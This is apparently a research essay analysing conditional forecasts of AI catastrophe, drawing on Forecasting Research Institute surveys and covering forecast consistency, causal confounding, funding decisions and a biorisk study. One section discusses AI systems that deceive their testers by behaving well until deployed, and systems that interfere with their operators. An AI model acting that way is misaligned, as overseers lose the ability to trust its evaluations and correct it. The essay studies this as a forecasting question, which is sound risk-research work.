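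The original superforecasters would be a better group to ask. In 2023, they said that a power-seeking shutdown would multiply their estimates by 2.4 on average, and a finding of deception by 3.2. FRI could ask whether they think either event has happened, and compare each person's new estimate with what that person predicted. It would also need to ask how their expectations of AI progress have changed since 2023, because faster progress could raise an estimate even if the incidents had no effect on it.

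## Whether stated conditional updates can be trusted

Until someone compares forecasters' predicted updates with their real ones, researchers can judge conditional forecasts only indirectly. They can check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent with each other, whether the forecaster gives the same answers when asked again, and how accurate the forecaster has been on questions whose outcomes are now known.

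### Answers that contradict each other

The averaging rule requires that P(c) × P(U|c) not exceed P(U). Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%, sees a 40% chance that specialists will still find alignment very hard in 2070, and would raise the estimate to 15% if they did. These numbers imply a 6% chance that specialists still find alignment very hard and catastrophe occurs, which is higher than the forecaster's 5% for catastrophe overall. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

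McCaslin and colleagues report that their participants often made this mistake at first, but don't give a rate. The survey software prompted participants to revise their answers only once per question. If the revised answers still failed the check, the researchers followed up after the survey. In the earlier interviews, one person gave incoherent probabilities for three events. The researchers left those probabilities out when they calculated the average update.

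A revision can pass the software's check without expressing what the person believes. The forecaster in the example could pass by lowering the 15% to 12%, which brings the product down to 4.8%. But that would mean that 96% of the total risk comes from worlds in which specialists find alignment very hard. Someone who just adjusted a number until the warning disappeared may not have meant to make such a strong claim.

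The check also misses some impossible answers about milestones that would lower the risk. For example, an expert might put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, give a research milestone a 90% chance, and say the risk would drop to 5% if it happened. The software would accept these answers because 90% times 5% is 4.5%, which is below 20%. But the remaining 15.5 percentage points of risk would have to come from the 10% chance that the milestone doesn't happen, and the risk in that case would be 155%. The main survey mostly avoided this problem because it described its alignment milestones as failures. A survey about research successes would also need to check the implied risk if the milestone doesn't happen, at least for experts with high estimates.

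### The same people asked twice

Most of the main survey's questions had appeared in a one-minute screening round, which the same superforecasters completed about two months earlier. For the questions due by 2030, McCaslin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the informativeness scores from that round and those from the 20-minute main survey (0.03, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.25 to 0.31). Two people had correlations above 0.8, five had correlations near zero or slightly negative, and the researchers lacked one person's earlier answers.

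Some of this has ordinary causes. The pathogen question, CQ30, was an unfinished draft in the first round that left the virus's contagiousness blank. One superforecaster's score for it fell from 43% of the maximum to 1.2%. The survey's format also changed between rounds, and two months of news may have affected people's views. By the main survey, the participants had also taken part in the long debate with experts that Rosenberg and colleagues organized.

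But the wording of CX30, the question about people shut out of banks and elections, did not change between rounds. The superforecaster whose extreme answer put it at the top of the 2030 list scored it at 1.8% in the first round and 25% in the second. Every respondent scored the question on deep learning revenue at zero after a minute's thought, yet it came second among the 2030 questions in the main survey.

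The most likely reason for the low correlation is time pressure. With a minute per question, many people will re-enter their current estimate and move on. If so, the 20-minute answers are better, and the low correlation mainly casts doubt on the screening round, which eliminated all the interpretability milestones. But the 20-minute answers may be nearly as erratic. The study collected them only once, so it can't show how consistent they are.

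Informativeness scores exaggerate small changes, so it helps to look at the underlying forecasts too. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between rounds was 0.37 for people's estimates of each event's probability and only 0.2 for their conditional forecasts. People also tended to consider the events more likely after thinking for longer, and the median estimate rose from 12% to 23%.

The results for 2050 to 2070 look far better, with correlations of 0.99 between informativeness scores and 0.92 between conditional forecasts. The 0.99 is probably so high largely because one participant gave an extreme answer on CX50 (a million deaths and a weak response) both times. A single extreme pair can produce a high correlation even when the other pairs disagree. Suppose three questions score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in one round and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in the next, a correlation of -1. If a fourth question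 scores 40 both times, the correlation for all four is above 0.99.

The 0.92 correlation may also overstate how consistent forecasters' updates are. A forecaster who puts the risk at 1% will tend to give conditional forecasts near 1%, and one who puts it at 0.1% will tend to give conditional forecasts near 0.1%. Their conditional forecasts would then correlate across rounds even if the updates themselves were close to random.

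The superforecasters' answers correlated at only 0.1 to 0.4 between rounds, except on CX50 and the power-seeking shutdown (ZA50). Both alignment questions, CX70 and VL70, are in this low range, so the superforecasters' answers on alignment are among the less repeatable in the study. The experts' answers can't be checked this way, because other people stood in for them in the screening round.

The 2024 survey on combinations of events is not an independent repeat either, because each participant received a document containing their own earlier answers, including their catastrophe estimate. This may partly explain why five of the seven left that estimate unchanged.

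### Learning of a milestone and bringing it about

Even a perfectly stable forecast might not be the one a funder needs. A funder wants to know how the risk would change if a grant made the research succeed, whereas a conditional forecast gives the risk someone would estimate on learning that the research had succeeded, for whatever reason. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay about using prediction markets to make decisions, explains that if the probability of A given B is 90%, then someone who observes B should expect A, but that this implies nothing about the chance of A if someone makes B happen.

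The second quantity is usually written P(U | do(c)), the probability of catastrophe if somebody brings about c from outside and leaves the other causes of catastrophe as they were. The two can differ when something else affects both the milestone and the risk. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which Kim Jong-un's hold on power affects both Hillary Clinton's chance of becoming US president and the chance of a nuclear attack. A market would then show a relationship between her election and an attack, but not how electing her would change the risk. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, jokes that a market would rate the blog's readers as more charming than other people because of who chooses to read it.

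Powerful AI is the obvious common cause of alignment milestones and catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and the milestone is a reliable method for verifying that an AI system does what its developers intend. Researchers could develop this method much more easily if they had powerful systems to test it on, so the forecaster gives it a 50% chance if powerful AI arrives and a 5% chance if it does not. The forecaster believes the method would halve the risk in both cases.

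| World in 2050 | Chance | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI, milestone reached | 20% | 5% |
| Powerful AI, milestone not reached | 20% | 10% |
| No powerful AI, milestone reached | 3% | 0.1% |
| No powerful AI, milestone not reached | 57% | 0.2% |

Weighting each risk by its chance gives a present estimate of about 3.1%. If the forecaster learns that researchers have reached the milestone, only two rows remain:

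P(U|c) = (0.20 × 5% + 0.03 × 0.1%) ÷ 0.23 ≈ 4.4%

The estimate rises by 40%, because the milestone is a strong sign that powerful AI has arrived. Bringing about the milestone has the opposite effect, since it leaves the chance of powerful AI at 40%:

P(U | do(c)) = 0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 0.1% ≈ 2.1%

If somebody prevented the milestone instead, the risk would be about 4.1%, twice as high. This forecaster would report a relative risk of 1.4 for research they believe halves the risk. A similar inference about whether AGI exists may explain why the superforecasters gave a lower estimate for a world with no aligned AGI.

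The calculation assumes that the research does not make powerful AI arrive sooner. If it did, the increase in risk could be real. In this example, the milestone would have to raise the chance of powerful AI from 40% to about 82% to cancel out its benefit.

A common cause can also make useless research look valuable. Suppose another forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and puts the risk at 2% if it is easy and 18% if it is hard, for an overall estimate of 10%. The research has no effect on either figure, but researchers have a 60% chance of reaching the milestone if alignment is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. If they reached it, this forecaster's estimate would drop from 10% to 4.3%, only because the milestone is evidence that alignment is easy. So neither the size nor the direction of an update proves whether a forecaster thinks the research reduces risk.

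McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their conditional trees to be causal, and their interviewers did not ask whether they were. That is reasonable when looking for warning signs, since any reliable correlate of danger is useful, but it makes the answers much less suitable for deciding which research to fund.

Interviewers could improve the question by holding the common cause fixed. If they told the first forecaster to assume that powerful AI exists in 2050, the forecaster would answer 5% with the milestone and 10% without it, which would show the milestone's benefit. Holding the difficulty of alignment fixed would be harder, because people might disagree about how difficult the problem had been even after someone solved it. For markets, Dynomight proposes committing in advance to make the decision at random, so that nothing else can influence both the decision and the outcome.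 Nobody can decide by lottery whether researchers will solve alignment, but a funder could draw lots between equally promising grant applications and ask forecasters what each possible draw would lead to.

### Reacting to imagined news

A conditional forecast also requires people to predict how they would react to evidence they have not seen. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, tested this in an online experiment with two bags of blue and orange balls. The computer selected a bag by a virtual coin flip and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many balls of each color each bag contained, and estimated the probability that the ball came from a particular bag. They did this ten times with different mixtures.

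One group saw the ball before answering. A second group answered for one imagined color, and a third answered for both possible colors before seeing the ball. A perfect reasoner would give the same answer for a blue ball in all three groups. For example, if bag A has 60 blue balls and 20 orange ones, and bag B has the reverse, there is a 75% chance that a blue ball came from bag A, whether the person sees the ball or imagines it.

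Participants who imagined the ball had an average error more than 50% larger than those who saw it. They also moved too little from their starting estimate, and their answers were noisier. Most academic economists asked to predict the result expected that thinking through the possibilities in advance would make no difference or would help.

Surveys about AI catastrophe resemble the condition in which participants imagined only one color, since they usually ask for a forecast if an event happens and leave researchers to calculate the forecast if it doesn't. Asking for both forecasts might not help much. In the experiment, considering both colors cancelled out the harm from hypothetical thinking only when blue was as strong a sign of one bag as orange was of the other. When the colors differed in strength, considering both had no effect. Most research milestones are unequal in this way, because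 success at something unlikely is much stronger evidence than failure.

All this suggests that forecasters might react more strongly to a real milestone than they say they would. But Aina and colleagues deliberately left out weak signals, and they cite other experiments in which people reacted too strongly to weak signals they had actually seen. Many superforecasters regard alignment milestones as weak evidence about extinction, so the result may not apply to them. The participants in the experiment also knew the exact contents of both bags, and no forecaster has comparable knowledge about AI. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply everyone's stated update by a correction factor.

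### Forecasts for 2100 and forecasts of 0.1%

Most evidence on forecasters' accuracy comes from much shorter periods than the conditional forecasts cover. McCaslin and colleagues point out that studies usually cover up to two years, and that the average question in one large comparison of superforecasters with other participants was open for 214 days. They also cite research by Tetlock and others on slow-moving variables in world politics. On at least some types of questions, experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation from base rates, though they were much less accurate than when forecasting two years ahead. That's mildly encouraging for long-range forecasting in general, but no one has a base rate for AI causing human extinction, and most of the conditional forecasts cover a period three times as long.

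Very small probabilities are difficult to test even over short periods. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.1% chance and another gives each a 1% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 90% by the first forecaster's estimates and 37% by the second's. If none does happen, the result favors the first forecaster by only about 2.5 to 1, although their estimates differ by a factor of ten. An update from 0.1% to 0.08% on the news of a research milestone is far too small to check against any track record.

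Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conclude in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-range substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. One response is *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting other skilled forecasters' answers. For example, two groups might each try to guess the other's median. If each group expects the other to think hard and answer honestly, its best strategy is to do the same. The organizers can also pay everyone now instead of waiting until 2100.

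According to a post Hadshar wrote with FRI, people who do well under reciprocal scoring also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether this holds for long-range ones. The method also has an obvious weakness, which is that a forecaster with a good reason to answer 5% scores better by answering 0.4% if they know the others will say 0.4%. If everyone shares the same mistaken view of alignment research, reciprocal scoring will reward them for it.

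In the main survey, McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters to estimate the concerned experts' answers as well as give their own. They paid a fixed sum for completing the survey, so nobody had a financial reason to be accurate on either. FRI has also tried conditional trees on baseball games, where results arrive within hours, but left the comparison with its AI results to future work. The baseball forecasts could show whether people update by about the right amount when a stated condition comes true, though not whether they understand AI risk.

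### The tournament's short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in FRI's 2022 tournament had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both had underestimated progress in AI. The institute's summary of the findings, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives the probabilities that each group had put on the AI results that came about:

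| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results surprised the experts, and surprised the superforecasters much more. If the results were independent, the experts' joint probability for them would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But all four clearly depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

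The superforecasters offset this with better accuracy on other subjects, and the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was a statistically insignificant 0.18 standard deviations. Members of the public did much worse. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions suited those rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

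The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is a reason to give group forecasts more weight than any one person's. This reason is weaker for the conditional trees study, which used simple averages over four to eight people, because a single answer can change such an average substantially.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-range accuracy with their estimates of the various existential risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so neither the concerned experts nor the skeptics can claim that more accurate forecasters agree with them.

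The absence of a correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 38 questions also covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. That makes them a noisy measure of how well anyone forecasts AI, and noise pulls correlations toward zero. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including the one about Nick Bostrom and AGI, to which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. FRI plans to study whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk. Even a clear answer would concern their present estimates, P(U), not their conditional forecasts.

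## Competing explanations for the small updates

If the earlier arithmetic is roughly right, news of an aligned AGI would lower the experts' estimate in the conditional trees study from about 17% to about 10% and leave the superforecasters' estimate at about a quarter of a percent. Several explanations could account for such small updates, and most also have implications for how forecasters would respond to other outcomes. For example, a forecaster who already expects alignment to succeed should raise their estimate sharply if it fails. Answers to the survey's other questions therefore provide a rough check on each explanation, though at most eight superforecasters and six experts answered any one question.

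### Success that forecasters already expect

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe this century at 10%. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that this figure already takes into account the large effort Ord expects people to make to reduce the risk. McAleese thinks the risk would probably be far higher without that effort. Someone with Ord's view should therefore barely change their estimate if they learn that people made the effort, but should raise it a lot if they learn that people did not.

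The experts' answers fit this pattern, since they had already counted about half of the benefit of an aligned AGI. The superforecasters thought an aligned AGI even more likely, yet their estimate of the risk would fall slightly if there were none. That could be because a world without aligned AGI may have no AGI at all, but this explains VL70 (high investment, alignment hard, little political attention) less well. VL70 comes true only after the world has spent $1 trillion on computing for machine learning, so AI development is very unlikely to have stalled. Yet if it came true, the superforecasters' estimate would rise only from 0.25% to about 0.33%. They do not seem to be relying on alignment research to keep the risk low.

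McCaslin and colleagues suggest a related reason. Skeptics in their own study and in the one by Rosenberg and colleagues tended to see alignment as an ordinary technical problem that people would probably solve when they needed to. On this view, an early breakthrough or failure would matter little, because the solution would come later anyway.

But the superforecasters gave VL70 a 38% chance, and people who are confident of a solution should think it unlikely. The superforecasters may have expected a panel nominated by Open Philanthropy's leaders to be pessimistic. Still, *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that the superforecasters who considered Joseph Carlsmith's six premises rated alignment as more difficult than he did, and were more optimistic only about what happens after developers deploy misaligned systems. Rosenberg and colleagues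 likewise found that their two groups disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and about how well society would respond to the danger.

Many skeptics may accept that alignment is hard and still expect people to contain the failures. If so, a breakthrough in alignment would lower their estimates of catastrophe only slightly, because it would prevent failures they already expect to survive.

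### Tests that a deceptive system could pass

An AI system with harmful goals might behave well in tests so that developers would deploy it. The rules for CX70 (no aligned AGI) account for this possibility, but they require the median safety researcher to be only 75% confident that the system is truly aligned. A forecaster who is equally confident has to allow for a one in four chance that it is not.

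That could hide a good deal of the benefit. Suppose an expert's 10% for a world with an apparently aligned AGI includes a 25% chance of deception, and that a deceptive system is as dangerous as having no aligned AGI at all, about 25%. The risk with a truly aligned system would then be only about 4%:

0.75 × 4.4% + 0.25 × 25.2% ≈ 9.6%

Some of the experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed had deception in mind. One expert's proposed warning sign for 2030 was that systems trained in normal ways would commonly give deceptive answers or interfere with their operators. Another imagined deceptive systems causing costly problems while nobody had good ideas about what to do.

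McAleese gives a different reason to discount an early success. Researchers can only experiment on the models they have, so a method that works perfectly on the models of 2027 could be useless on later systems if those use other designs.

Doubts about deception are a poor explanation for the superforecasters' answers, though. If they already suspected that systems might deceive their testers, a confirmed case should not change their estimates much. But the finding of deception in ZD30 would multiply their estimates by 3.2 on average, compared with 1.1 for the experts, who gave it a 66% chance and so mostly expected it. The 3.2 is probably due to one or two people, since no single forecaster could consistently hold both that multiplier and the group's average chance of 32%. Even so, the experts' answers look more like those of people who have already allowed for deception, and the experts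 made larger updates on CX70.

### Dangers that alignment does not remove

A perfectly obedient AI system could still help someone make a weapon. Rivalry between developers is another risk. McAleese argues that the winner of a race might be whoever skipped alignment, because aligning a system is an extra problem on top of building it. He compares this with nuclear fusion, which people used in hydrogen bombs in the 1950s but have yet to use in a power station.

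Developers might also ignore a method that works. One expert in the conditional trees study listed as a warning sign people worried about extinction having minimal influence on the main efforts to build transformative AI. McCaslin and colleagues turned this suggestion into a question. Evidence of minimal influence can include less than 5% of the research staff at one of the top three laboratories working mainly on safety topics relevant to existential risk.

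If rivalry accounted for much of the risk, news of an arms race should raise people's estimates. The survey asked about an AI arms race by 2030, which each group gave a chance of just under 40%, but the question barely changed either group's estimates. The average relative risks were 1.0 for superforecasters and 1.1 for experts. However, the question defines a race by spending and market structure, so a forecaster could fear rivalry and still learn little from the result. A race counts if the US and Chinese governments both invest heavily in AI while their researchers collaborate less and neither economy is far ahead, or if private investment is very high and no technology company dominates.

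Misuse fits the superforecasters' answers better. Their estimates would nearly double if experts judged extinction-level pathogens feasible and fairly cheap, and would rise by half if AI became involved in controlling nuclear weapons. The experts' estimates would fall by a fifth in the same pathogen scenario, and nobody asked them about nuclear weapons. Misuse may therefore explain part of the superforecasters' indifference to alignment, but there is little sign that it limits the experts' updates.

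People expect smaller disasters to have different causes again. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, members of its expert panel most often expected critical-infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, then transport accidents and deliberate weaponization. Better alignment might prevent some of the errors, but probably few of the cyberattacks that people order.

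### What a milestone reveals about AI progress

A successful alignment method may be a sign that powerful AI has arrived, which could cancel out the good news.

If that explains the superforecasters' answer on CX70, the arrival of powerful AI should be enough to worry them. One question that McCaslin and colleagues took from Metaculus tests this fairly directly. The answer is yes if, before 2040, a machine outscores at least two of three graduate students from leading universities (one each in physics, mathematics and computer science) on a two-hour exam that experts designed to favor the students.

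| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the machine wins | 60% | 53% |
| Relative risk if it does | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Implied relative risk if it does not | 0.4 | 1.0 |

On average, the superforecasters would not change their estimates. The four experts who answered would move from an average of 16.8% to about 24% if the machine won and to about 7% if it did not. The arrival of powerful AI could therefore hide much of the benefit of alignment in the experts' estimates, but not in those of the superforecasters, for whom McCaslin and colleagues proposed this explanation.

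This doesn't rule it out for the superforecasters. No AGI by 2070 would be a much stronger reason for reassurance than a machine failing an exam in the 2030s. They also responded to at least one sign of rapid progress, with an average relative risk of 2.5 if revenue from deep learning kept doubling every two years.

### Random answers

With so few participants, the differences between questions could all be noise. The superforecasters' average POM VOI for CX70 fell from 0.71% in the one-minute round to 0.37% in the main survey, while their average for VL70 rose from 0.38% to 0.54%, which reversed the order of the two questions.

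Noise can't explain a low score, however, because POM VOI is never negative, so random errors push it up. Suppose a superforecaster puts the risk at 0.25% and gives a 50% chance to an event they consider unrelated to it. If they carelessly enter 0.3% as the conditional forecast for one outcome, the averaging rule implies 0.2% for the other, and the POM VOI is about 0.29%. The actual alignment scores were 0.28% for OpenAI's announcement, 0.37% for CX70 and 0.54% for VL70. Careless rounding by people who saw no connection could have produced scores about that high.

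The experts' 14.7% for CX70 is harder to dismiss. An expert at 16.8% who saw no connection would have to enter a forecast about 13 percentage points from their real view to get such a score. But one or two extreme answers among the six could still account for much of the average.

### A chain of three links

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and their effects multiply. Take an expert at 17% who hears that researchers have reached a milestone. With invented values, suppose that:

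- misalignment accounts for 70% of the risk;
- there is a 60% chance that the milestone reflects a real solution;
- if the solution is real, there is a 50% chance that developers apply it where it matters.

If a real solution removes all the risk from misalignment wherever developers apply it, the new estimate is:

17% × (1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 17% × 0.79 ≈ 13.4%

This expert believes that a real solution in full use would cut the risk by 70%, but the news lowers the expert's estimate by only 21%. A superforecaster who accepted the same three values would lower their estimate from 0.25% to 0.20%.

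Because the links multiply, strengthening the weakest one by a given number of percentage points always helps the most. In the example, ten more points of adoption would lower the estimate by another 0.7 points, and ten more points of confidence in the solution by 0.6. The balance changes with the values:

| Main source of doubt | Risk from misalignment | Solution is real | Developers apply it | Estimate after the milestone | Estimate if the weakest link were 100% |
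|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No single source | 70% | 60% | 50% | 13.4% | 9.9% |
| The solution may be false | 70% | 20% | 80% | 15.1% | 7.5% |
| Developers may not use it | 90% | 90% | 10% | 15.6% | 3.2% |
| Most risk has other causes | 30% | 80% | 80% | 13.7% | 6.1% |

The smallest update comes from the forecaster who doubts only that developers will use the solution. This person is already 90% sure that the research has worked, and confirmation would lower their estimate by less than 1.5 points. A law that made every developer use the method would lower it by a further 12 points. The forecaster in the last row thinks most of the danger comes from a source that better alignment research can't reduce.

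These calculations treat the milestone as a complete surprise. If the expert in the first row had already given it a 50% chance, the 17% would already include half of the expected benefit. The risk would be 19% without the milestone and 15% with it, so reaching it would lower the estimate by 2 points instead of 3.6.

The real experts' answers on CX70 imply much stronger links. Their estimates were about 25% without an aligned AGI and 10% with one, a relative drop of about 62%. Three equally likely links would each need a probability of about 85% to produce that drop. People who worry so much about AI seem unlikely to be that confident about every step, so part of the drop is probably indirect. For example, an aligned AGI would show that alignment was easier than they feared.

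### Assuming a rate instead of a milestone

McAleese considers whether it would be better for superintelligent AI to arrive sooner or later, so he needs to estimate how fast alignment research reduces the risk. He guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, or perhaps 90% or more if nobody had ever worked on alignment. He assumes that each further year of research removes about one percentage point, which would bring the risk close to zero after about 50 years.

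McAleese describes the figures as very uncertain. His assumption that risk falls in a straight line is also a guess. Researchers may solve the easy problems first, which would slow later progress, but their number is growing and their work should become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer. He argues that the average rate will be linear even if progress is not, but being able to calculate an average afterwards doesn't justify assuming one in advance. If each year's research removed 2% of the *remaining* risk, the first year would have the same effect as in his model, but the risk after 50 years would still be 18%. It would take about 300 years to reach 1 in 1,000, a level at which he suggests the problem might be considered solved.

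This kind of error matters little for one of his main comparisons. Natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add about 0.0001% of existential risk a year, so an extra year of alignment research would be worth far more even if he had overestimated its effect tenfold. A funder needs a better estimate, because with a tenfold error in either direction, the problem could take anywhere from 5 to 500 years.

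The model does show how research can be valuable without changing anyone's forecast. Someone who accepts it and is sure that superintelligence will arrive in 2042 would put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, because they expect 20 years of research to lower the risk by one percentage point a year. Their estimate would stay at 30% as long as the work went to plan, but would rise to 31% if everyone in the field took a year off.

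### Larger updates about epidemics

Forecasters in another FRI study gave much larger updates. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), researchers recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. They asked for the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change if language models acquired certain abilities. A summary of the results, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives these median estimates from the experts:

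| Scenario | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same ability, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safety rules. The law would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures would cut the risk by 68%, removing almost nine tenths of the increase that the new ability had caused.

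That reduction is far larger than any the superforecasters' answers on alignment imply, but the question was also much easier to interpret because the researchers held the AI ability fixed and changed only the safeguards. CX70 combines the two, because an aligned AGI is both powerful and safe. If the biology researchers had asked only about a world with both the dangerous ability and the safeguards, the median expert's estimate would have risen from 0.3% to 0.4%, and a reader might have concluded that safeguards make epidemics more likely.

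The experts also had a specific causal path to think about. A non-expert has to get useful instructions from a model and then buy genetic material, and each safeguard blocks one of those steps. In the alignment questions, forecasters had to work out for themselves how an interpretability result or a panel's verdict would prevent a disaster.

*Enforced adoption* probably mattered as well, since in the scenario the measures were in place and the law required the screening. In the chain calculation, the reduction would double from 21% to 42% if adoption were certain. To reach 68% with the same share of risk from misalignment, the forecaster would also have to be about 97% sure that the solution was real. If the chain is a fair guide, a law alone would not have produced such a large update, and the experts must also have thought that the safeguards would work. That is easier to believe of a safeguard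 that blocks a purchase than of one that deals with a system's hidden goals.

The *shorter horizon* may have contributed, because attackers would have had little time to find a way around the rules by 2028. Estimates from FRI's expert panel hint at such an effect, since the ratio of risk under rapid AI progress to risk under slow progress was 12.5 for 2030 but only 5 for 2100. However, that ratio concerns AI progress rather than safeguards, and a short horizon does not by itself make a safeguard effective.

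The study did not vary these features one at a time, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters about the same screening measures as a voluntary code and as a law, and for both 2028 and 2050. The generalist forecasters answered the questions about AI abilities similarly to the experts, which suggests that generalists do make large updates when a question describes a clear mechanism.

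Surprise may also partly explain the fivefold increase for the virology test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, so their baseline of 0.3% could have included little of the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, later found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top virologists by April 2025. Based on the median forecast, this finding should have raised the experts' estimate for 2028 toward 1.5%, unless other news offset it.

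A later study examined how forecasters reacted to actual results, from a randomized trial that Active Site ran in mid-2025 to measure how much access to language models improves people's laboratory skills. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They expected the risk to be twice as high if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. Their forecasts also moved much closer together, unlike those in the long debates about AI extinction, but they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so the results may not explain all of the convergence.

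### What funders and researchers can infer

How much risk a grant removes depends on how much it raises the chance of reaching a milestone, and on how much reaching it would *cause* the risk to fall:

risk removed = (increase in the milestone's chance) × [P(U | do(¬c)) − P(U | do(c))]

The update after success contains neither quantity. Two invented research agendas, each of which would lower the risk by 5 percentage points if it succeeded, show how misleading it can be:

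| | Expected success | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance without the grant | 90% | 5% |
| Chance with the grant | 92% | 5.2% |
| Update on success, without the grant | 0.5 points | 4.75 points |
| Risk that the grant removes | 0.1 points | 0.01 points |

A funder who ranked the two agendas by the size of their updates would choose the one less likely to succeed, even though the same grant would remove ten times as much risk if it went to the other. With different numbers, the agenda less likely to succeed could easily be the better choice, so a funder can't tell which one to support from the updates alone.

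Of the questions from the conditional trees interviews, JL30 comes closest to what a funder needs. It relies on a survey of alignment leaders about what research from 2022 to 2030 achieved. But the survey would measure the value of all that research together, and one more grant might add much more or much less than the average grant.

Conditional forecasts can still help if researchers collect more of them. A funder could ask forecasters to hold AI capability fixed and to estimate separately the chance that a method works and the chance that developers use it. If forecasters expected the method to work but gave adoption a 10% chance, it would make sense for the funder to consider paying for cheaper implementations or for work on rules that require developers to use it. The forecasts would not show what either option costs.

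A funder who accepts the superforecasters' starting estimate of 0.25% can't expect alignment research to remove more than a quarter of a percentage point of risk. That is much less than the experts' figures allow, but it isn't negligible. In the chain calculation, the milestone lowered a superforecaster's estimate by about 0.05 percentage points. If the disaster would kill nearly all of the world's eight billion people, that reduction would avoid about 4 million deaths in expectation.
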